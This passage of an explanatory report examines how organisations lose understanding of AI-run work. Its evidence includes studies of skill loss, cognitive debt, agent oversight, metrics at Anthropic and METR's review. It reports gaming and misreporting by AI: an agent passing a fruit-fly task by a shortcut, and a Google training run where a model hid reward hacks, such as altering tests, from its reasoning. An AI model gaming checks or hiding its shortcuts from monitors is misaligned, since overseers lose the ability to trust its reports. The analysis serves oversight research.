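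Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. It may also be that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI, since it did not raise their detection rate.

The two results may not conflict. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

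Other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that unaided detection rates held up over three years after the introduction of AI, although Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors also improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six endoscopists and reported that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. With only six doctors, differences in talent could account for much of the improvement.

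### Supervisors, experts and newer agents

Most people who supervise an AI-run operation are less involved in the work than these participants were. The programmers wrote prompts, read answers and pasted or approved code, and the doctors handled the camera themselves. A manager whose agents decide refund claims overnight is more like the participants reading code they had never seen, who missed a third of the faults and raised more false alarms. The manager may do even worse, because those participants knew there were faults to find and had only a short program to search.

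The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas employees can ask colleagues who know more. But even when everyone understands their own part, a company can run into trouble if nobody knows how the parts fit together. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning only in small numbers of people, and that companies' usage data, which cover huge numbers of people, don't record what they learn. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

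Experts may fare better or worse than the students and junior developers who made up most of the programming samples, because they have more knowledge for judging an AI's work but also more to lose. In the fault-finding experiment, participants who rated their own programming ability higher found faults faster, but among those with the same self-rated ability, each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault. The evidence on experienced endoscopists is also mixed, since their detection rate fell in Poland but hardly changed in Norway.

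The AI systems in the programming experiments were also much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, for example, and Alakmeh and colleagues used GPT-4o. Better agents make fewer mistakes on tasks of this size and can probably explain their work more clearly. But companies also give them larger jobs. Participants in the fault-finding experiment could read a whole program in two or three minutes, which nobody can do with a large system that agents have built.

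Unaided ability is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. A manager who suspects that the refund agents are accepting fake photographs, for example, can ask another AI system to look for the cause. A fairer test would be to plant a fault in the agents' rules and let the manager look for it with any tool except the agents themselves. The manager's unaided ability matters most when no other system is available, when the second system makes the same mistake as the first, or when the two disagree and somebody has to decide which is right.

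## What surveys and practitioners report about lost understanding

Experiments on individual programmers can miss what happens to a team that works with AI for months. Most of the evidence about teams comes from people describing their own work, and many of them call the loss of understanding "cognitive debt".

### A student team that could no longer change its product

In a February 2026 blog post, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described a team of students building a software product for an entrepreneurship course. The students had been adding features quickly, but by week seven or eight they could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code. When Storey looked into it with them, they found that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system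 were supposed to work together.

Storey drew on the computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 argument that a program consists of both its code and a "theory" in the minds of its programmers, who know what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how to change it. In a follow-up post, Storey described cognitive debt as building up across a team when its system changes faster than the members' shared understanding of it. No member has to understand the whole system. If four people each understand a quarter of it and know whom to ask about the rest, the team may have little cognitive debt. The debt grows if one of them leaves and nobody else learns that person's quarter.

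The story illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence about AI. Student projects also stalled before AI could write code, and Storey does not report how much AI this team used or how teams that used less fared in comparison.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three kinds of debt. The examples from a refund desk are invented.

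| Kind of debt | What is missing | Example on a refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code that is easy to change | The $50 limit for automatic refunds appears in eleven separate places |
| Cognitive | Shared understanding among the people responsible | Nobody knows which agent decides when two rules conflict |
| Intent | A record of goals, constraints and reasons | Nobody wrote down why one region needs no photographs |

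Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, since it can tidy code and write tests, but to make cognitive and intent debt build up faster. A company that measured only code quality could then see steady improvement while its staff understood less. The debts also worsen one another. When the reasons for decisions aren't recorded, newcomers can't form an accurate picture of the system, and people with an inaccurate picture write worse code. A team can clean up messy code years later but may be unable to recover the reason for a decision.

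It can be hard to tell which debt a team has. Storey's blog post attributed the students' trouble to cognitive debt, but the later article attributes it to both cognitive and intent debt, because the students had also failed to write down their reasons.

Other researchers use "cognitive debt" to describe an effect on individuals. Oertel and colleagues cite a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest neural connectivity and felt the least ownership of their work. Because the study tested individuals, it can't show whether a team still understands its software.

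Some practitioners think the new name is unnecessary. Michael Würsch, for example, argues that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good tests should prevent the problem. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes it so easy to add to a system that even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately.

### A review of 76 practitioner sources

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) collected what software practitioners had written about lost understanding since early 2025. They searched Google and sites such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit for texts that combined a phrase like "cognitive debt" or "lack of understanding" with terms for software development and AI. They also followed references, added texts they already knew, and asked an AI model to suggest more.

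The researchers found 135 candidate texts, and 92 met the criteria for inclusion. They then gave each text 0 to 2 points on each of five measures: its author's authority, evidence, objectivity, date and purpose. They kept the 76 texts that scored at least 5 out of 10, so a text could be included with no points for evidence. The final set contained 58 articles by practitioners, 11 by companies or vendors, five preprints, an industry report and a technical document.

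The practitioners describe developers who can't explain code they have added to a product, even though it passes every test. The gap usually stays hidden until somebody has to change the system or deal with a failure. They blame several things:

- Developers accept polished output without thinking it through.
- Agents produce code faster than a team can absorb it, so reviewers read less closely.
- Deadlines reward speed.
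- What an agent worked out during a session can vanish when the session ends, whereas a departing engineer leaves notes and messages behind.

One writer says that a failure that takes ten minutes to fix when someone understands the system takes four hours when nobody does. Others report that engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, that knowledge becomes limited to a small group, and that newcomers take longer to learn the work. One of them found that the team spent the time it saved writing code on reviewing it, so it delivered no faster.

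Some proposed warning signs are metrics many companies already collect, such as the average time to recover from a failure and the share of changes that cause one. If these metrics do track cognitive debt, a loss of understanding will eventually appear on the dashboard. But a refund desk with no serious failures all year would have no recovery times to examine.

Other proposed signs could give earlier warning. A team could pick frequently changed files written mostly by AI and test whether two engineers can explain each one. It could count the rules in its system whose reasons nobody knows. It could also watch for developers who paste error messages into a chat window without first guessing the cause. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using comprehension scores to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't understand. They also call for research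 to develop and validate such measures.

The review maps opinions, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. The number of sources mentioning each problem would be weak evidence of how common it is among software teams. People who write about cognitive debt have usually noticed it or have a view on it, and a team that understands its system has little reason to write an article that the review's search would find.

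The sources are also less independent than a reader might assume from their number. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's first post. The researchers left out texts that merely restated that post, but one source they kept uses Storey's exact words about the students to list what teams wrongly blame. Storey also co-wrote the review, which includes two of Storey's posts. The review is a good guide to what a company might look for, but the agreement among its sources is only weak evidence that the problem is widespread.

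### People responsible for agents they can't supervise

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who had used coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found the agents' code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Relying on tests is sensible if they cover everything that matters, but a developer who does so may not find out what the tests leave out.

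In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case where the number was right even though the work was wrong. They talked with scientists and observed their discussions in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. They also interviewed people who build and use agents elsewhere.

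In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

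Suppose five flies move at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 millimeters per second. An agent that estimates their average speed from the third fly alone gets the right answer, 12. If it uses the fifth fly next time, its answer will be 50% too high. A supervisor who had seen only the first result would have no reason to expect the error.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** users understand what the agent can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
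- **Observation:** users can see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** users can direct how it works, for example by limiting which data and tools it may use.
- **Intervention:** users can stop it, correct it or undo its work in time.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A button that stops every agent is of little use to the head of a refund desk who can't tell that the agents have started accepting fake photographs. Passi and Singh found that the companies building the agents they studied concentrated on intervention, and to some extent control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. They suggest that a confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

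A complete record does not solve this problem if it takes too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to name the two cities where US presidents were born that are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them.

Passi and Singh conclude that organizations often make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the means to supervise it. They call such a user a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The user takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Supervisors need time, training and the authority to stop the agents, and only their employer can provide these.

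The fieldwork shows how such a failure can go unnoticed, but not how often. Scientists testing agents look for mistakes more carefully than most supervisors can, so an ordinary workplace might have missed the fruit-fly error. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### What auditors and executives say about their own companies

The professional association ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. More than half (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 43% were highly confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators. While 36% said that people approve most AI actions in advance,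 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions.

These answers concern explanation and correction, two of the three tests of understanding. They suggest widespread uncertainty, but a privacy officer who doesn't know how to shut down a system may work with an engineer who does. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) similarly reports that 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it gains if companies feel unprepared.

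Dataiku (2026) found similar gaps in a survey it commissioned from Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers at large companies. Of these, 87% said AI agents were already embedded in critical operations, but only 25% had a full real-time view of all the agents running. And 29% said they had repeatedly been asked to justify AI results they could not fully explain. Dataiku sells software for governing AI, so it has an interest in such findings.

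Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), which covers 950 senior business leaders, suggests that companies become more confident in their AI governance as they use more AI. Among leaders whose companies had fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing an independent audit of that governance within 90 days, compared with 7% among those still running pilots. The companies with fully integrated AI may have learned to manage it well, but nobody carried out the audits, and Grant Thornton sells advice on AI governance.

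People's confidence is not a reliable measure of their understanding. Storey cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. People who have lost the most understanding might therefore report the least concern. The surveys also can't show that understanding has fallen, because they did not measure the same people's understanding of their operations before they had AI. A company could get better evidence cheaply by asking managers how long a shutdown would take and then timing one in a drill.

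### Whether the debt can be worth taking on

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar objects that the word "debt" makes a reasonable choice sound like a mistake. Families take out mortgages to own a house decades sooner, and businesses borrow to expand. A start-up may be right to accept messy code if that lets it reach customers before its money runs out. Haldar thinks a team can likewise accept some loss of understanding in order to move faster.

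Haldar also points out that programmers have always advanced by forgetting the lower layers of a system, which leaves them room to think about the higher ones. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and nobody could design an app while thinking about the physics of the processor. On this view, people should aim to understand the layer that matters for the decision in front of them.

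Some software teams accept code before anyone understands it well, put off understanding it, and later rely on AI to maintain it. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) report this in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, for which they interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. The paper also describes teams that plan to keep only the specifications, tests and infrastructure, so that agents can rebuild the code when necessary. AI does seem to speed up the work, since 16 of the 20 interviewees said it had made implementation faster and none said slower.

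A rough calculation shows when skipping the study of a component saves staff time. By the practitioner's figures, a failure takes ten minutes to fix with understanding and four hours without it, a difference of 3 hours and 50 minutes. If learning how the component works would take 20 hours, skipping that study saves time as long as the component fails no more than five times before the team replaces it. A prototype that will last a month probably meets this condition. The calculation leaves out what customers lose while the system is down, which could easily reverse the answer.

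Borrowers need to know how much they owe. A mortgage statement gives the balance, interest rate and payment dates, but a team that has skipped the study doesn't know how often the component will fail or how long each repair will take. If the team also wrongly believes it understands the component, it will tend to underestimate the debt. Haldar recognizes this risk and asks whether people understand what they are taking on. Haldar also accepts that agents, unlike a trusted compiler, still make mistakes, and that people are bad at monitoring agents.

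Lyu and colleagues found that when a provider updates its AI model, an agent may start behaving differently even though the team using it has changed nothing. What the team knew about the agent may then be out of date. A team that no longer understands its code could rebuild it from the specifications, but it has to be able to tell whether the new version is right, and 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy sign of whether an agent's output was good. Rebuilding also works only if the specifications record what the system is for, so a team can carry cognitive debt (lost understanding) more safely when it has little intent debt (missing records of the system's purpose).

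A company can sometimes manage without knowing exactly how much understanding it has lost if there is a limit on the possible loss of money. For example, if software outside the agents' control stops all refunds once they reach $5,000 in a day, and someone checks the payments every evening, fraud can cost the company at most $5,000 before a person can notice. Its leaders might reasonably decide not to study how the agents judge each photograph. But the cap doesn't protect honest customers whose claims the agents wrongly refuse, so the company needs a separate check on refusals.

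The comparison with a mortgage also holds only if the borrower repays the loan. A manager who cuts the time for studying the agents may earn a bonus for lower costs and move to another job before anything goes wrong. The supervisor who remains then has to explain a system that nobody gave them time to learn.

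## AI laboratories whose research and code are largely produced by AI

AI laboratories are closer to being AI-run operations than most of the software teams surveyed, because they can use new models before anyone else and have handed much of their own programming to AI. Anthropic has published figures on its staff's output, asked staff which skills they fear losing, and let outsiders examine its internal data. Google has described a training run in which the usual warning sign became rarer while the problem grew.

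### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

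The share of code written by AI depends on what one counts. Anthropic's leaders have estimated it at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed an earlier claim of 90%. Redwood guessed that AI wrote about half of the merged lines at that time, but that the share might be close to 90% if one counted every script that was at all useful. The newer 80% figure covers only merged lines and misses some of Claude's work.

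According to the two 2026 figures, engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and at most 20% of it lacks Claude's name. That 20% could be as much as 1.6 times all the code they merged in 2024. People who spend their days directing agents are unlikely to type more than before, and Anthropic notes that the code without Claude's name includes automatically generated code, so people probably type well below 20% of the total.

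Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Engineers have little reason to inflate the number, since the company does not reward them for lines of code, but Claude may use more lines than a person would for the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, calculates that eight times the code implies more than twice the output per researcher if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

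The staff's estimate falls in between. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more skeptical and suggests correcting such estimates for low-value tasks that people would not have done without AI.

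An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to read today's volume at the same pace, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now also reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tried this automated reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had let all those bugs through, so the reviewer adds protection. But it missed the other two thirds, and an engineer who leaves the reading to Claude will know less about the code when a missed bug causes a failure.

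### What the staff feared losing

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 records of staff working with Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. They estimated that, without Claude, they would not have done 27% of the work it helped with.

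The records suggest that people also supervised Claude less closely. Over six months, the average number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Still, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

Several people worried about their skills. One said that engineers who debug a hard problem alone read a lot of irrelevant code and learn how the system works along the way, but Claude goes straight to the problem, so they get the fix without learning this. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks Claude how to use it, and can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

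Anthropic calls the resulting problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried less about being unable to program alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something clever in a dangerous way, as a talented junior engineer might, and that only someone with experience would have recognized the problem. Bainbridge described much the same problem in industrial plants, but Anthropic's engineers were still doing some of the work by hand.

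Some staff also talked to each other less about technical questions. One said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer missed being asked for help by junior colleagues, though the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their teams worked together. When engineers ask Claude instead of each other, the team's shared understanding could weaken even if each person learns more, because their colleagues don't find out what they asked.

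Other employees weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but expected to get them back if they were needed. Another doubted that programming would return to the way it was. Some occasionally solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

The study recorded what people believed about their skills but did not test those skills. The answers were not anonymous. Of the people Anthropic contacted directly, only 31% replied, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to volunteer. Employees of an AI company may exaggerate how much its product helps them. They have less reason to exaggerate their fears, so the fears they report are somewhat more believable, although people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond.

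Anthropic's later experiment with the Trio software supplied part of the missing test. Developers who used AI learned measurably less about a new tool, but most of them were junior, and none was supervising a familiar system. *When AI builds itself* includes a few remarks by employees from the spring of 2026. One had not written any code for about five months. Another felt unnecessary on days when everything worked, but said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is close to the pattern in question, in which a loss of understanding stays hidden until something breaks. But it is a single anonymous remark, and the company chose which remarks to publish.

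### When Claude also supplies the measurements

Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, which the company cites as evidence that the code works. The company also has Claude judge whether each coding session succeeded. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

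Either a better model or less attentive users would produce these results. Suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in 30 of 100 sessions and engineers notice 80% of the mistakes. They correct 24 sessions, and the other 76 appear successful. If the engineers later notice only half of the mistakes, they correct 15 sessions and the apparent success rate rises to 85%, although Claude has not improved. Inattention can hardly explain most of a 50-point rise, because Claude also improved greatly on outside tests. But it could explain a few points, and a manager watching the success rate would mistake those points for improvement.

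A separate judge may catch mistakes the user missed, but a judge built on the same model is less independent than a mechanical check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Anthropic also used a Claude judge to evaluate research decisions. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The judge, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment overall. In 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20%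 of the time.

Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, but even a clear rule may not measure what matters in the company's real systems.

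Outside tests are also becoming less able to measure what models can do. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was about as much as it could measure without writing new tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful in AI research are also getting harder to measure. To know how fast its models are improving, a laboratory therefore has to rely more on its internal figures and on the judgment of people who can interpret them.

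### METR's examination of Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. A staff survey was central to the argument, but METR considered it too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, such a mistake would change the result by five percentage points.

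METR's next examination was much more extensive, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

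METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about the figure, and different methods of estimating the acceleration gave different answers.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
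|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Scores of Anthropic's models on its own combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analyzed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy.

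METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It reported that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

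Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, its researchers think they produce about four times as much, and its models improve about twice as fast. These figures need not conflict, because they cover different dates and measure different things. Faster coding also speeds up research only until something else, such as the time an experiment takes to run, becomes the limit. A leader who watched only the amount of code merged would greatly overestimate how fast the models were improving.

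Readers outside the company can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

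METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Even people with full access to the evidence find it hard to tell how fast the work is going. News coverage tended to omit this uncertainty. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without giving the range or saying that the finding covered only well-specified tasks.

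The acceleration may also be particular to Anthropic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some components of the research, but people remained involved.

### An estimate just below two

METR's other document concerned a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested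 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was true of the central estimate of 1.97. But a reader might reasonably imagine a factor of 1.3, and would plan differently than someone who knew it was 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, an invented but moderate figure, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2.

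The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent models available only inside Anthropic raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who knew only the released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed.

Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock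 market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A threshold is a form of diagnostic control. People commit to it in advance, when they have less reason to argue that an awkward result doesn't count. However, estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 lead to opposite answers even when nobody can tell them apart. A company could reduce this problem by setting the threshold on a probability, for example by starting extra precautions once it estimates a 20% chance that the true figure exceeds two. With the invented standard error, an estimate of 1.97 would easily have triggered the precautions. Someone would still have to estimate the probability honestly, which requires questioning the data and assumptions, as METR's staff did in their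 interviews.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts at Google

At Google, a measure stopped working because of how the company trained a model. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of "reward hacking", which means earning credit in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For instance, a coding model might alter the tests so that its faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

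*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

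To see what this means for someone reading the reasoning, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies directly to that number.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadruples, while that of open ones falls by about a tenth. A developer who counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement.

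Training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. The second option still earned the reward for the shortcut, so training could favor it even if the model had no plan to deceive. Similarly, if a company penalized refund agents whenever their notes admitted that they had not verified a photograph, some agents might verify more photographs, but others would just leave the admission out of their notes.

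In a comparable run that Google also examined, the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Two small runs are not enough to establish how large the effect would be in a production model, but they are a good reason for Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

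The developers discovered the problem because they could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. If they had judged the run only by the reasoning, they would have stopped seeing the shortcuts just as their figures improved. Laboratories can also overlook an ability because nobody has built a test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what its reasoning reveals, but that nobody knew this when the model came out because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

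### Whether laboratories can still correct their systems

None of this shows that the leaders of Anthropic or Google have lost the ability to correct their systems. They have uncertain measurements, worried staff and more code than people can comfortably read, but neither company has published tests comparing what its leaders understood before and after AI took over the work. Some of what they don't understand, such as how far AI will speed up research, is new, so nobody understood it before either.

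Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics. Comparing them with the eventual results would test how well the company understands its own progress, but outsiders can't do this because the forecasts are among the redacted evidence. Forecasting is hard even for specialists, and Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

The published evidence on correcting problems is fairly encouraging. Google found the hidden shortcuts and could explain why they had become harder to see. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a few lines of explanation and access to the affected computers. Claude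 tested settings one by one, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic estimates would normally take two or three days.

Anthropic was better off than before, as measured by how fast it repairs failures. The engineer's ability to fix a fault without Claude matters little when Claude is available and did not cause the fault. A mistake by Claude would be a harder test of that ability, especially if Claude had reviewed the work and missed it. The people in charge would then need a way to find the mistake without relying on Claude, and Anthropic has not published evidence of how quickly they could do so.

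## Case reports from automated businesses

Companies outside the AI laboratories have also had to find mistakes made by automated systems, sometimes while customers waited and large sums were at risk. The table compares six cases using the same four questions. Several only partly fit the claim that good metrics can hide a loss of understanding, and two involve ordinary software or pricing algorithms rather than AI agents.

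| Case | What looked good | What the people in charge did not know | What revealed the problem | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A compliance review of its trading controls | One server still held old code that could not stop trading | Huge unexplained positions on a monitoring screen | 45 minutes to stop the orders |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Homes bought and profit per home | What the homes would sell for | Falling estimates of resale prices | About five months from raised offers to closure |
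| Klarna, from 2024 | Volume, speed and average satisfaction | Possibly how well its AI handled harder queries | Not published in detail | About 15 months to a public change of course |
| Amazon, 2025–26 | Possibly the share of engineers using AI | What an AI tool could do, or how reliable its advice was | Outages | Up to 13 hours per outage |
| Andon Labs, 2025–26 | Profit from vending machines, but not from its shop or café | Errors in the agents' plans and notes | Customers and staff who noticed them | Minutes to months |
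| Kuse, 2026 | Completed work | What the work contained | Not stated | Not stated |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fault. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

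Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares already traded, so that the router would stop once it had filled the customer's order. The fault developed in four steps:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone turned Power Peg on again, it would no longer know when to stop.
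3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.
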